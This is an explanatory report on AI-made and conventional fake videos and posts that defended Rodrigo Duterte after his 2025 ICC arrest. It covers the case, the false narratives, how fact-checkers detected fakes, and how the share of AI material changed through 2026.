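# AI-made videos defending Rodrigo Duterte after his arrest in March 2025

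## The arrest and the false posts that followed

Rodrigo Duterte was president of the Philippines from June 2016 to June 2022. Before that, he was mayor or vice mayor of Davao City, in the south, for more than two decades. On 11 March 2025 Philippine police arrested him in Manila. By the next day he was in The Hague, in the custody of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for crimes against humanity, war crimes, genocide and aggression. The court wanted him for killings in his "war on drugs".

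False posts supporting Duterte began spreading within hours of his arrest. The journalism professor Yvonne Chua reviewed 20 months of fact checks in *'He's coming home'* (2026) and found that a few of the early posts were made with AI tools, but invented quotations and old footage of unrelated crowds were far more common. AI-made pictures, sound and video made up a larger share later. In this report, an AI-made video is one whose pictures, voice or both were generated or altered with AI.

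### The case in The Hague

After becoming president in 2016, Duterte launched a nationwide campaign against drugs, similar to one he had run in Davao. According to government figures cited by Human Rights Watch (2026), police and drug agents killed 6,252 people in anti-drug operations between July 2016 and May 2022. That count leaves out the victims of unidentified gunmen, who, according to Human Rights Watch and other monitors, worked at the behest of local police and officials. In 2020 the UN human rights office estimated that at least 8,663 people had been killed, and Philippine rights groups and the country's Commission on Human Rights think the real number may be three times as high. ABC News' *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court* (2026) therefore gives a range, from just over 6,000 up to 30,000.

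Duterte faces three counts of crimes against humanity. One covers murders in and around Davao while he was mayor, which prosecutors attribute to a "Davao Death Squad" that he allegedly founded and led. Another covers the killing of supposed "high-value" drug suspects in 2016 and 2017, and the last covers murders and attempted murders during police "clearance operations" in poor neighbourhoods and villages between 2016 and 2018. The charges listed 76 murders and two attempted murders when judges confirmed them in April 2026, according to Interaksyon's *ICC confirms trial against Duterte* (2026). By the start of the trial, the list had grown to 84 murders and the same two attempted murders. Prosecutors call it a sample of a much larger number. The defence argues that the killings do not amount to crimes against humanity, and that the prosecution plays the most profane parts of Duterte's speeches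 but skips the parts where he told police to obey the law.

Many of the false posts concern the court's jurisdiction. The Philippines joined the ICC on 1 November 2011. Duterte's government gave notice of withdrawal on 17 March 2018, after the prosecutor had begun a preliminary examination of the killings, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The court claims jurisdiction only over alleged crimes from the period of membership, up to 16 March 2019, but its judges did not authorise a full investigation until September 2021, two and a half years after the country had left. Two appeals judges argued in 2023 that this was too late, and Duterte's lawyers made the same argument in May 2025. The pre-trial judges rejected it that October, reasoning that the preliminary examination, which predated the withdrawal, was enough, and that a government should not be able to escape the court by leaving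 once an examination has started. The appeals judges upheld that ruling in April 2026, with one partly dissenting.

The dates below come mainly from the procedural history in the ICC's *Decision on the confirmation of charges against Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026). "Interim release" means release from detention before or during trial.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 March 2025 | ICC judges issued a sealed arrest warrant |
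| 11 March 2025 | Philippine police arrested Duterte on his return from Hong Kong |
| 12 March 2025 | The Philippines surrendered him to the court |
| 14 March 2025 | He made his first appearance, by video link from the detention centre |
| 12 May 2025 | The Philippines held midterm elections |
| 26 September 2025 | Judges refused interim release; the public version of the decision followed on 10 October |
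| 28 November 2025 | Appeals judges upheld the refusal |
| 26 January 2026 | Judges found him fit to take part and kept him in detention |
| 23–27 February 2026 | The hearing on the charges took place; Duterte waived his right to attend |
| 6 March 2026 | Appeals judges upheld his continued detention |
| 22 April 2026 | Appeals judges upheld the court's jurisdiction |
| 23 April 2026 | Judges confirmed all three counts and sent the case to trial |
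| 30 November 2026 | The trial opened and Duterte, aged 81, pleaded not guilty |

The trial has just begun. In its first week the judges heard Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler, and Philip Alston, a former UN special rapporteur. Prosecutors may call up to 100 witnesses, and the court will break for the holidays by 14 December, as Gulf News' *From Maria Ressa's emotional testimony to Duterte's own words* (2026) reported. A verdict is not expected before 2028, according to Interaksyon's *Duterte led 'slaughter of civilians', prosecutors say at ICC trial opening* (2026).

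### The Dutertes and the Marcoses

The arrest came during a feud between the country's two most powerful political families. In 2022 Ferdinand Marcos Jr. and Duterte's daughter Sara had campaigned together as the "UniTeam" and won the presidency and vice-presidency by landslides. In January 2024 the elder Duterte told a cheering crowd that Marcos was a drug addict, and Marcos replied that Duterte was speaking under the influence of opioids. The BBC's *Philippines* described the exchange as the clearest sign so far of a split in the alliance. In early 2025, a few weeks before her father's arrest, the House of Representatives impeached Sara Duterte over alleged misuse of funds, unexplained wealth and murder plots.

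Marcos denied any role in the arrest, according to Asia News Network's *2025 sees ties between Philippine President Marcos, VP Sara Duterte break*. The government said it had honoured a commitment to Interpol, the international police organisation that passed on the warrant. Duterte's camp accused Marcos of giving away national sovereignty by letting a foreign court take a man whom Philippine courts could have tried, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Marcos-Duterte Power Struggle in the Philippines*.

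Many Filipinos sympathised with Duterte. Sara Duterte led Marcos by nearly two to one in polls after the arrest, according to Asialink's *A bruised presidency in the Philippines*. Supporters rallied in Manila for Rodrigo Duterte's 80th birthday on 28 March 2025, so a video from that spring showing a pro-Duterte crowd could be genuine.

Votes were also at stake, as Duterte was running for mayor of Davao in May 2025 and his party had candidates for the Senate. In Context's *Fake news and dirty politics flood Philippine social media* (2025), Celine Samson, who heads verification at the media nonprofit VERA Files, linked the volume of false posts to the coming election. The electoral motive remained after that vote. The Supreme Court threw out Sara Duterte's first impeachment on technical grounds, but the House impeached her again. According to The Straits Times' *Impeachment trial of Philippine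 V-P Sara Duterte to open in divided Senate* (2026), the Senate trial that began on 6 July 2026 was set to frame the 2028 presidential race.

### What the posts claimed

The word "kidnapping" was circulating before the Duterte family used it. Nine days after the arrest, Chua (2025), in *Duterte arrest sparks disinformation surge, spinning tales in his favor*, reported that identical posts calling any arrest on an ICC warrant a kidnapping had appeared both before and after police acted. The known facts weigh against that description. As Ancla (2025) explained that same week in *FACT SHEET*, a court had issued a warrant, Interpol had transmitted it, and Philippine police served it at the airport. But a fact check cannot easily refute the word "kidnapping", because it is partly an opinion about legality. Related claims were easier to test. Some posts claimed the ICC had denied issuing any warrant.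 Others passed off two acquaintances of the First Lady, photographed beside her at a film festival in Los Angeles, as the judges who signed it.

Mateo and Clapano report in *Fake news peddlers on overdrive after Duterte arrest* that a related claim, that the ICC "does not have jurisdiction", was among the most repeated that VERA Files encountered. The claim was wrong from the start if it meant that the court had no claim over Duterte at all, but two appeals judges supported it as a legal argument, and the court did not finally settle the question until April 2026. Posts announcing that judges had already thrown the case out were false.

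Other false posts invented support from foreigners and celebrities. By 20 March 2025, fact-checkers had found at least three fabricated statements attributed to Donald Trump, including a threat to impose heavy tariffs on the Philippines unless it brought Duterte home. A quotation made up on the day of the arrest had the comedian Vice Ganda praising Duterte. Reddit jokes about lawyers from American television taking the case were shared as fact in large pro-Duterte groups, where Saul Goodman of *Better Call Saul* was presented as a real law professor. Trump's hostility to the International Criminal Court is real. The US has imposed sanctions on it, and Trump joined Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in a statement against it (Cole, 2026, *Nobel Peace Prize winner waves at Duterte as she testifies*). That made later rumours of an American rescue more plausible, though no rescue took place.

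Other posts accused relatives of people killed in the drug war of lying. Whether Duterte is criminally responsible for particular deaths is for the trial to decide. But his own government counted more than 6,000 killings, and Philippine courts have convicted nine police officers in five drug-war cases. Both facts contradict the idea that the killings were invented.

The most durable false story was that Duterte was coming home. Various posts claimed that he had won release, landed in Davao, beaten 57 charges (he faces three) or been acquitted. The court refused him interim release every time the question came up. Chua found that these rumours were no more common after court decisions than in quiet weeks, and fact-checkers were debunking some version of them in every month she studied. Hope, rather than news, seems to have sustained them. False claims about judges and evidence did follow the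 court calendar.

### How people make the fakes

These stories travelled in several formats, and only some of them require AI.

| Kind of fake | How someone makes it | AI needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Quote card | Puts invented words beside a person's photo, often under a news outlet's logo | No |
| Recycled video | Reposts real footage of one event with a caption naming another | No |
| Edited clip | Cuts real footage or lays a different soundtrack over it | No, though AI can help |
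| Voice clone | Has software imitate a particular person's voice reading a new script | Yes |
| Animated photo | Has software make a still portrait move, often with lips matched to a soundtrack | Yes |
| Fully generated scene | Has a video model create people and places that no camera filmed | Yes |

The categories overlap, since a post may add a cloned voice to recycled footage. Deepfakes can also fall into more than one category. The term means an AI-made video, image or recording that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. It covers an AI clone of Trump endorsing Duterte but not an AI-generated street interview with someone who does not exist.

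Ordinary editing could be very effective. In February 2025 a TikTok user took footage of a pro-Marcos rally and replaced the chants with "Duterte!". Marcos supporters had done the same in 2022 with a rally of the opposition candidate Leni Robredo, so a false soundtrack is not evidence of AI. To show huge crowds in March 2025, people reused scenes from Argentina's 2022 World Cup celebrations and from anti-government protests in Serbia. The AI material that Chua described that month was still images of crowds rallying behind "Duterte senators" and of a sculptor posing with an imposing statue of the former president.

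Better tools were already on sale in March 2025. Anyone with a modest subscription could clone a voice from a short recording, make a photograph appear to speak, or generate a few seconds of video from a written description. OpenAI's video generator Sora had been open to paying users since December 2024, but its clips were silent. To make an invented person talk, a creator had to produce the voice with one tool and match the lips to it with another, and poor matching could reveal that the video was fake.

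Google removed that step on 20 May 2025 when it introduced Veo 3, which generates video, speech and background sound together from a single prompt. Users could now make a passable interview with a nonexistent student or market vendor from one sentence of instructions. Veo 3 launched ten weeks after the arrest and eight days after the midterm elections, so it could not have been used to make any fake posted at the time of either event.

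### Who checks the claims

Much of what is known about this material comes from a small group of newsrooms that publish fact checks. VERA Files, one of three outside organisations that check posts for Facebook in the Philippines, received about 300 tip-offs in the two weeks after the arrest, well above its usual number. Agence France-Presse (AFP), the French news agency, and PressOne.PH, a local online outlet, also check Philippine claims.

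Rappler's position is more awkward because its chief executive, Maria Ressa, was the prosecution's first witness against Duterte. According to *Maria Ressa* (Geronimo, 2026), she testified from 1 to 3 December 2026, partly about the propaganda that had shored up support for his government. Her role in the case gives Duterte's supporters a ready reason to dismiss Rappler's fact checks, so a matching verdict from AFP or another outlet is useful. It doesn't make the fact checks wrong, and readers can often compare them with the original footage.

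Tsek.ph pools the work of many such groups. The coalition relaunched on 7 February 2025 for the midterm elections with 24 partners from the media, universities and civil society. Five are news organisations accredited by the International Fact-Checking Network, the profession's standards body. Chua, who is Tsek.ph's project coordinator and a founder of VERA Files, wrote the two broadest overviews of the false posts, so they are not independent of each other. The first is a March 2025 survey of Tsek.ph's articles. The second is a November 2026 analysis that draws on AFP, Rappler, VERA Files, PressOne.PH and three other Philippine outlets.

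## What fact checks of single videos found

One of the clearest deepfakes from the weeks after the arrest attacked Duterte. On 18 March 2025, an Instagram account with 3,165 followers posted a video in which the American basketball player LeBron James appears to call him the "Massacre King" and demand his conviction. A Philstar.com fact check carried by Tsek.ph found that James had not commented on the arrest. Duterte's supporters mostly used simpler methods at that stage, particularly when they wanted to show that he had support around the world.

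### Praise from abroad

In March 2025, people who invented foreign support for Duterte usually did so in text. VERA Files, in *Trump statement on Duterte arrest fake*, checked statements attributed to Trump and Putin. In one, Putin supposedly ruled out peace in Ukraine until the court changed, but no reputable outlet had reported it. In a fabricated news article with an AI-made illustration, Putin refused to attend peace talks while Duterte was in detention. Screenshots of the article appeared on a midterm candidate's verified Facebook page on 17 March. The supposed author told AFP she had not written it, according to Tsek.ph's *Fabricated news article frames Duterte's arrest as obstacle to Russia-Ukraine ceasefire*.

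Also on 17 March, a Weibo user posted a three-minute clip that appeared to show Sara Duterte defending her father in fluent Mandarin. It drew tens of thousands of views. She speaks some Mandarin, but not that well. In a fact check carried by Tsek.ph, AFP matched the footage to a press briefing she had given in English in The Hague the day before. The original broadcast proves that the Mandarin speech was fake, and AI dubbing is the most likely explanation.

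In a survey of the first nine days, Chua mentions no AI-made video of a foreigner, real or invented, praising Duterte, though such videos may have circulated without reaching a fact-checker.

A deepfake of Elon Musk from March 2025 promoted a cryptocurrency platform rather than defending Duterte. Allauigan described it in PressOne.PH's *Deepfaked videos pit Elon Musk vs Marcos Jr.* In a doctored ABS-CBN news bulletin on Facebook, the fake Musk accuses the Philippine government of hiding his platform and says a deposit of 15,000 pesos could earn millions a month. A deepfake of Marcos then promotes the same platform. The Musk footage came from a May 2024 interview, and the Marcos footage came from an 18 February speech on another subject. The post had 1,700 shares.

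The clip Allauigan described was probably a scam, and nothing in that account mentions Duterte. Scammers used the faces of politicians from both camps. VERA Files' *Video of Marcos endorsing trading program with Elon Musk AI-manipulated* examined another clip, in which a voice clone of Marcos recommends an investment platform, with his lips matched to the words. In August 2025, VERA Files' *Video of Sara Duterte 'exposing' investment scheme is ALTERED* covered the same kind of pitch with the vice-president as the presenter, but the fact-checkers said only that AI was likely used. These clips shouldn't be counted as political support for Duterte, even though they may have made Marcos look bad.

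An AI-made still image of men working on an enormous bust of Duterte spread in May 2025 with the caption "ART made by Netherland People". Allauigan (2026) found in *Soft imagery, alternate realities* that content mills were producing such tributes at their fastest rate that month. One Facebook page posted the image on 13 May, the day after Duterte was re-elected mayor of Davao, and it drew 36,000 reactions, according to VERA Files' *Duterte sculpture in The Netherlands is AI-generated* (2025). Another page used the same caption two days later and got about 217,000 reactions, according to a check by student fact-checkers at FactRakers that Tsek.ph carried. Some commenters thanked the Dutch, although both captions included the hashtag #AI.

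On 15 July 2025, a TikTok user posted a clip in which an AI voice clone of Trump tells Filipinos that corrupt politicians are robbing them and that they should "rise up". Trump is on screen for the first four of its 29 seconds, and his lips don't match the words. VERA Files, in *Video of Trump urging Filipinos to fight against corrupt politicians AI-manipulated* (2025), traced those four seconds to his 22 June address on the American strikes against Iran, in which he did not mention the Philippines. By 23 July, the TikTok post had 865,300 views and a Facebook copy had 1.6 million. The use of AI is well established, but the link to Duterte is weak because the quoted speech never names him and could have been useful to any opponent of the Marcos government.

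People also continued to use older tricks. In November 2025, they were sharing a video of Trump in front of a crowd chanting "Duterte!". VERA Files' *Trump did NOT join crowd chanting for Duterte* (2025) reports that the crowd, at Yankee Stadium in New York that September, had actually chanted "U.S.A." However, later graphics updated the old joke about American television lawyers by putting real stars on the defence team. VERA Files' *International celebrities as Duterte's defense lawyers fake* reports that these graphics bore the small diamond that marks images from Google's Gemini.

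### The victims' families

Ephraim Escudero died in 2017, aged 18. Reuters reported in *After Duterte's arrest, drug war victims face abuse and online falsehoods* (2025) that his body was found with his hands bound and his head wrapped in packaging tape. After the arrest, his sister Sheerah held up his portrait in an interview with the broadcaster News5 and welcomed Duterte's detention.

Days later she came across a Facebook video in which her brother seemed to say, "I'm alive, not dead. Are they paying you to do this?" A pro-Duterte influencer with 11,000 followers had made it from the News5 interview, according to Al Jazeera's *AI and disinformation fuel political tensions in the Philippines*, published in July 2025. The post quickly drew thousands of views, and other users copied it to other platforms. Al Jazeera calls the video AI-generated but relies on an interview with Escudero and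 describes no technical test. The evidence for AI is therefore weaker than in the Trump case, though making a portrait talk was easy by then.

AFP checked what seems to be a separate clip, since it differs in every detail from the Facebook video of Escudero's brother and no source connects the two. In this clip, which a TikTok user shared on 18 March 2025, Escudero holds a portrait of another man. That man then appears, claims to be her ex-boyfriend, and says in Visayan, a language of the central and southern Philippines, that she told people he was dead when he was "just here working". AFP searched for the on-screen headline and found the original News5 report of 15 March, in which she holds a different picture. News5 confirmed that someone had edited its report. Tsek.ph, which carried the check, filed it under "altered", and swapping a picture in this way does not require AI.

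The abuse of Escudero is better documented than either clip. Strangers called her a liar and a drug addict, and one told her addicts should be beheaded. She told Reuters she avoided booking taxis under her name. On 4 April she and other relatives asked the Philippine authorities to investigate the threats. Al Jazeera attributes her daily harassment to the AI-made video. That may be partly right, but Reuters found similar abuse of other bereaved mothers, lawyers and human rights workers, and did not mention fake videos of them.

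A later fake targeted protesters without using a victim's photograph or stolen footage. A reporter interviews a man at a street protest who holds a placard reading "EJK Killing" (EJK stands for extrajudicial killing) and says he came only because someone had promised him incentives. Domingo (2025), in *Video of news reporter interviewing protester, AI-generated*, found the watermark of Google's Veo in the corner, gibberish on the other placards and a microphone from the nonexistent "Thrillchaser News". The Facebook video had just over 40,000 views when PressOne.PH published the check on 14 July.

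### The schoolboys and the fish vendor

Veo 3 produced the most widely seen clip of this kind less than four weeks after the model's release. The Facebook page AY GRABE posted the clip on 14 June 2025. It shows a street interview with AI-generated boys in white school uniforms who oppose Sara Duterte's impeachment and call it politically motivated. One asks why anyone would single out the vice-president when other offices have confidential funds too. Four days before the post, the Senate had sent her case back to the House instead of trying it.

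Senator Ronald dela Rosa, who had led the drug war as Duterte's police chief, shared the clip the next day. He wrote that even children understood what was going on, and that "yellows" (liberals) and communists should listen. AFP noted in *Philippine politicians share AI-generated interviews supporting VP Duterte*, a check published by Tsek.ph, that the country's 24 senators act as jurors in an impeachment trial, so dela Rosa was commenting on a case he might have to judge. When people told him the video was AI-made, he replied, "I am agreeing to the message not to the messenger." Philstar.com's *Dela Rosa draws flak over AI video of students* (2025) quotes his replies at length. Sara Duterte saw no problem with sharing an AI video that supported her, provided no one turned it into a business.

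Dela Rosa was partly right. The strength of an argument about confidential funds doesn't depend on who makes it. But people watch street interviews partly to learn what the public thinks, and the vice-president's brother Sebastian used the clip that way. He said it proved that liberals lacked the support of the young, according to an AFP report that Tsek.ph carried. The clip cannot prove that, because the boys in it were invented. The presidential palace's press officer, Claire Castro, objected on other grounds, saying on 16 June that false material from high officials erodes trust.

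In a video from the other side, an elderly woman selling fish scolds 18 senators for locking up the poor who steal while protecting a vice-president who, she says, stole millions. It also had millions of views and a faint Veo watermark. Its maker, Bernard Senocip, told AFP that such characters let people voice opinions without attracting criticism, and the maker of the schoolboys video claimed to have collected its opinions from real students, Fortune reported.

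### How fact-checkers establish that a video is AI-made

VERA Files' *Clip of students calling VP Sara impeachment 'selective justice' is AI-GENERATED* (2025) describes each stage of its check of the schoolboys clip. The fact-checkers first looked for the earliest copy. They found at least six versions in circulation and traced the clip to AY GRABE, a page that describes itself as making content with AI. Its post carried the hashtag #AI and, when VERA Files checked, an AI label from Meta. Rappler's *Video of students opposing Sara Duterte impeachment is AI-generated* (2025) had found the hashtag but no label, perhaps because Meta added the label between the two checks.

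They then examined the picture for errors and found that the tricycles in the background have no legible number plates. Other observers noticed two different school logos on one boy's shirt and gibberish on the street vendors' signs. A Veo watermark is visible in the bottom right corner. Google's consumer tools also embed an invisible watermark called SynthID in what they generate, and Google's detector found it in 23 of the clip's 29 seconds, covering the whole interview.

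Finally, VERA Files sent the clip to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, an Indian group that tests suspect media for newsrooms. The unit ran three commercial detectors, and all rated the video as probably AI-made. The SynthID signal had already left little doubt. It is much stronger evidence than a visual error such as a blurred number plate, which poor camera work or heavy compression can also cause. A missing signal would have proved little, because other companies' generators do not add SynthID.

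A reverse image search is more useful when someone has altered real footage. The fact-checker uploads a frame, and a search engine looks for matching pictures on the web. If it finds the original recording, anyone can compare the two. Finding the original can take time. Fact-checkers went through recordings of Castro's briefings until they found the same clothes, podium lighting and stray strands of hair as in a manipulated clip of her apologising to the Dutertes, according to VERA Files' *Claire Castro did not apologize to the Dutertes, video is AI-manipulated*.

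Many fact checks also quote a score, often 98% or 99%, from a detector, which is software trained on real and AI-made examples. The score measures how strongly a new file resembles the AI-made ones, but readers can easily mistake it for the chance that the file is fake. Working out that chance also requires knowing how often real videos score as high and how common AI-made videos are among those tested. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of AI-made clips and 10% of real clips get a score of 99%.

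| AI-made clips among 1,000 tested | AI-made clips scoring 99% | Real clips scoring 99% | Chance that a clip scoring 99% is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

Fact-checkers mostly test clips that already look suspicious, so their results are probably close to the bottom row. A platform that scanned every upload with the same tool would be close to the top row, and most of its alarms would be false. Agreement between several detectors helps, but less than it seems, because they may have been trained on similar examples and make the same mistakes.

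Detectors can also miss AI-made images and videos. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, used Hive to test a video of the Italian prime minister Giorgia Meloni in a scarf with nonsensical Arabic lettering. Hive, one of the tools that Philippine fact-checkers use most, rated the video only 45.9% likely to be AI-made. In February 2025, before Duterte's arrest, a detector flagged all but one of the photos in a set that supposedly showed huge crowds for his Senate candidates, according to VERA Files' *Photos of huge crowd for 'Duterte senators' AI-generated* (2025). The remaining photo could have been real, or the detector could have missed it.

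Some clips are only partly AI-made. In March 2026 a Facebook page posted a video in which Trump appears to say he prefers Marcos to Duterte because Marcos is more obedient. VERA Files, in *Trump did NOT say he 'likes' Marcos over Duterte* (2026), found AI-made audio laid over unrelated footage. A detection tool that examines only the pictures could miss the fake audio, because the pictures are real.

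Even a flawless fact check leaves the size of the audience uncertain. Rappler recorded 7.3 million views for the video of the schoolboys, Philstar.com 7.6 million, and VERA Files 8.6 million across the reuploads. These counts were taken on different days and cover different sets of copies, and one person can account for several views. A watermark does not identify who typed the prompt or anyone who may have paid for it. The comments show that some viewers thought the boys were real, but people who comment are not a representative sample. Viewers who know that a clip is fake may also share it anyway, as dela Rosa explained.

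### Judges and speeches in 2026

In March 2025, Duterte's supporters shared real footage of the ICC's president, Tomoko Akane, telling the European Parliament about the limits of the court's founding treaty, and passed it off as a ruling in his favour, according to Tsek.ph's *Pro-Duterte posts misrepresent ICC chief's comments on court's jurisdiction*. By December, a quote card was claiming that the appeals judges had reversed their refusal of interim release, though the court had issued no such decision. VERA Files called the judge's face on the card "likely a deepfake" in *ICC did NOT reverse its denial of Duterte's interim release* (2025).

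In an AI-made video circulating by June 2026, ICC judge Joanna Korner appears to say that Duterte should not be in prison, and on-screen text adds that the court has no jurisdiction over the Philippines. The detector Hive rated the speech 99% likely to be AI-made, and another detector, Sightengine, gave a screenshot the same score, according to a Rappler check republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. The ICC had no record of the remark. Many commenters believed it and hoped that Duterte would soon be home. VERA Files debunked the claim on 2 June but reported that it had resurfaced by the end of July (*Posts resurfaced FAKE claim that ICC judge said Duterte should not be imprisoned*, 2026).

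Some of the fakes from 2026 were easy to spot without detection software. PressOne.PH's *Video of a pro-Sara Duterte rally is AI-generated* (2026) examined a video said to show 32 million people gathered in Davao on 12 May. The city has fewer than two million residents.

A fake speech by Duterte was more plausible. It spread from 16 September 2026, the day he first appeared in person before the court. For two minutes he thanks his followers, asks them to pray for his daughter in her impeachment trial and urges them to share the video. VERA Files, in *Clip of Duterte seeking support for daughter VP Sara AI-MANIPULATED* (2026), found no trace of the speech on the family's official accounts or the court's website. A reverse image search led to the Facebook page Edd AI, which had labelled its post "AI-generated" and "satire". Such labels are easy to remove. Carreon, in *Rodrigo Duterte did not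 sing Pilipinas Kong Mahal*, found that a 2025 AI-made clip of Duterte singing a patriotic song had an "AI content" label on TikTok, which someone cropped out for YouTube.

In the first week of the trial, another clip appeared to show Duterte calling the ICC a "defender" of countries. Du (2026), in *Duterte did not describe ICC as 'defender' of countries during trial*, found that no transcript of his proceedings contained the words and that someone had added the audio to court footage. Whether the voice is a clone, an impersonator or old recordings cut together, the transcripts show that he did not say this in court.

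## How much of the false material was made with AI

Nobody has counted all the false posts about Duterte's case, so estimates of how many involved AI rely on counts of fact checks. Fact-checkers and academics have made these counts at several points since the arrest. The counts suggest that AI was involved in a small share of the false posts in March 2025 and a larger share by the autumn of 2026. But they used different samples and definitions of AI, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

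### The first weeks

By 19 March 2025, Tsek.ph had gathered 127 fact checks from its partners, going back to early February. Chua found that nearly a quarter concerned Rodrigo Duterte's arrest, which had happened eight days earlier. The impeachment of his daughter, Sara Duterte, had accounted for 18% over six weeks. Of the false narratives about the arrest, 83% favoured him. Posts about the impeachment were more mixed, and a third were hostile to her.

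Chua also found 73% of the claims about the arrest on Facebook, 43% on TikTok, 20% each on Instagram and YouTube, 17% on X and 7% on Threads. These percentages, like the 83%, are consistent with a base of 30 articles, so a difference of one article would change each by about three points.

Chua also reports that 92% of the claims appeared on at least two platforms, which is harder to reconcile with the other figures. The platform shares add up to 180%, an average of 1.8 platforms per claim, but if 92% of claims appeared on at least two, the average would be at least 1.92. Some copies may have been on sites missing from the list, such as Weibo or Reddit, or Chua may have calculated the 92% from a different total.

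Several later accounts repeat these numbers, but all rely on the same count. Tsek.ph published its own short summary. Chi, in *Fake rallies, false quotes*, reported the findings for Philstar.com, a founding member of the coalition. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ) gave the 83% as "slightly over 80%" in its review of the year.

The March survey does not give the percentage of false material made with AI. Nearly all its examples are quote cards and misused footage, though a short passage covers AI-made still images. According to VERA Files, quote cards were the leading format of false material in the 2019 elections, but in the 2022 elections, 82 of the 218 items its fact-checkers examined were videos, 45 of them from TikTok. The mix of formats had therefore changed considerably before AI video tools were widely available, so a shift from quote cards to video is not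 in itself evidence of AI.

### The midterm campaign

The first count to separate AI from ordinary editing covers the official campaign for national office, from 11 February to 10 May 2025. *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race* (Gonzales and Chua, 2025) examined the 35 distinct altered claims that Tsek.ph's partners identified in that period. Eleven of them (31%) probably involved deepfake technology; of those, ten had manipulated audio and nine had manipulated video. The other 24 were "shallowfakes" made with ordinary editing: recut clips, doctored photos and invented screenshots of social media posts.

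The 31% is a share of altered material only. A genuine old clip with a false caption would not normally count as altered, and such clips were among the most common kinds of false material after the arrest. Tsek.ph had collected 127 fact checks on all subjects with more than seven weeks of the campaign left, so the eleven deepfakes were probably well under a tenth of everything it checked.

Few of the eleven deepfakes concerned the arrest. Gonzales and Chua name two that did, the Mandarin speech attributed to Sara Duterte and the LeBron James video. The James video attacked Duterte, so only the speech defended him over the arrest.

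Other deepfakes promoted Duterte's allies in the election. One animated a photo that the First Lady, Liza Araneta-Marcos, had posted from Rome, so that she appeared to dance in a campaign video for Duterte's Senate candidates. Another used software called Pippit to create a Caucasian-looking presenter who endorsed Apollo Quiboloy, a detained religious leader whom Duterte backed for the Senate. Gonzales and Chua also classify the fake quarrel between Musk and Marcos as an attempt to discredit the government, although it was probably a scam. There are so few cases that reclassifying this clip changes the political share of the deepfakes by nine percentage points.

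### What Rappler and VERA Files counted

Individual newsrooms have published tallies too. Rappler's *Engineered lies* (2025) covers the newsroom's 545 fact checks on all subjects in 2025. Of these, 109 were about Rodrigo Duterte and another 38 were about his daughter. Deepfakes made up 6.61% of the total, or 36 fact checks, and typically advertised "miracle cures" for chronic diseases. VERA Files' *Disinformation to surge as warring political factions brace for 2028 presidential race* reports that 118 of the 329 political claims VERA Files checked in 2025 were about the father or the daughter, and that most of those were in their favour.

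A later tally, Rappler's *Inside the pro-Duterte playbook* (2026), covers only the ICC case. Between March 2025 and February 2026, 107 of Rappler's 540 fact checks dealt with it. Duterte's supposed release was the most common subject, with 42 unique claims and 15 fake quote cards. Fake court updates accounted for at least 29 claims, and attacks on the court's jurisdiction and procedure for 26. Nine fact checks dealt with rumours that he was dying or too frail for trial. Most of the posts about his release used spliced videos, quote cards and photos of ICC prosecutors, none of which requires AI.

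Rappler also says it identified at least 21 deepfake claims debunked in May 2025 alone, and describes this as a surge that benefited Duterte's allies in the midterms. This is hard to reconcile with the year-end figures. If both tallies used the same definition and the same fact checks, May accounted for at least 21 of the year's 36 deepfakes, yet the typical deepfake that year advertised medicine. Many of the 21 may also have been advertisements, or the later tally may have counted more kinds of material.

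The second explanation is plausible, because Rappler uses the word "deepfakes" for AI-made pictures of Duterte statues. Allauigan counted posts rather than fact checks and found 77 distinct posts of AI-made Duterte "art" from one network, which peaked in May. Captions described the works as real objects made by ordinary Filipinos from coconut shells and recycled items. So at least one kind of AI-made material, still pictures of Duterte "art", was already plentiful two months after the arrest.

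### The count for 2026

The longest series is Chua's analysis of 544 fact checks that seven newsrooms published between 12 March 2025 and 27 November 2026. Chua counted a fact check and its translations and video versions as one, but counted checks of the same claim by different outlets separately. She sorted 538 of the 544 by narrative. Nearly a third concerned Duterte's release, custody or the outcome of his case, including 86 on claims that he was free or coming home.

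The false stories stayed much the same, but their formats changed. In the first weeks, the main formats were quote cards and recycled videos. In the third quarter of 2026, 32% of the fact checks involved "AI-generated or edited images, audio or video".

That looks almost identical to the 31% from the midterm campaign, as if nothing had happened in between. The two percentages measure different things.

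| Count | Period | Share of what | What qualifies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzales and Chua | February–May 2025 | 35 altered claims, all subjects | Likely deepfakes | 31% |
| Rappler | All of 2025 | 545 fact checks, all subjects | Deepfakes | 6.61% |
| Chua | July–September 2026 | Fact checks about Duterte's ICC case | AI-generated or edited images, audio or video | 32% |

Chua's 32% includes much more than AI-made video. In August 2026, for example, Facebook users were sharing the claim that the ICC had rescheduled proceedings because Duterte's illness had worsened. VERA Files' *ICC did NOT reschedule Duterte trial over worsening illness* (2026) concluded that the accompanying photo was AI-made, though detection tools gave it scores of only 40% and 63%. The claim was false with or without the photo, because although the court had cancelled a status conference, the trial was still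 due to start in November. In June, a pro-Duterte page had also posted AI-made photos of Duterte in the courtroom, although he had yet to attend a hearing in person, according to VERA Files' *Photos of Duterte in ICC courtroom AI-GENERATED* (2026).

The 32% can't be read as the share of AI-made videos, though the third quarter included some, such as the fake speech from September in which Duterte asked for support for his daughter. The word "edited" is also ambiguous. If it means edited by any method, the figure includes cutting and splicing, which were common in 2025.

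Counting each outlet's fact check separately also affects the AI share. At the average pace of Chua's series, a quarter would contain about 80 fact checks, and 32% of those would be about 25. If five newsrooms debunked the same AI-made video, it would account for a fifth of the AI total. Newsrooms are most likely to check the same fake when it is already popular, so this way of counting gives some rough weight to popularity.

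### Whether the rise is real

A fair comparison needs an early figure that covers the same subject and uses an equally broad definition, and the Tsek.ph counts allow an estimate. Besides the two deepfakes about the arrest, Gonzales and Chua found three shallowfakes about it, making five altered claims by 10 May 2025. Dividing these by the roughly 30 fact checks about the arrest published by 19 March gives a share of one in six. The real share was probably lower, because fact-checkers kept publishing about the arrest through April and May, though including AI-made stills that Tsek.ph filed under other verdicts would raise it somewhat. On this estimate, the share had about doubled by the third quarter of 2026, even if "edited" includes ordinary editing.

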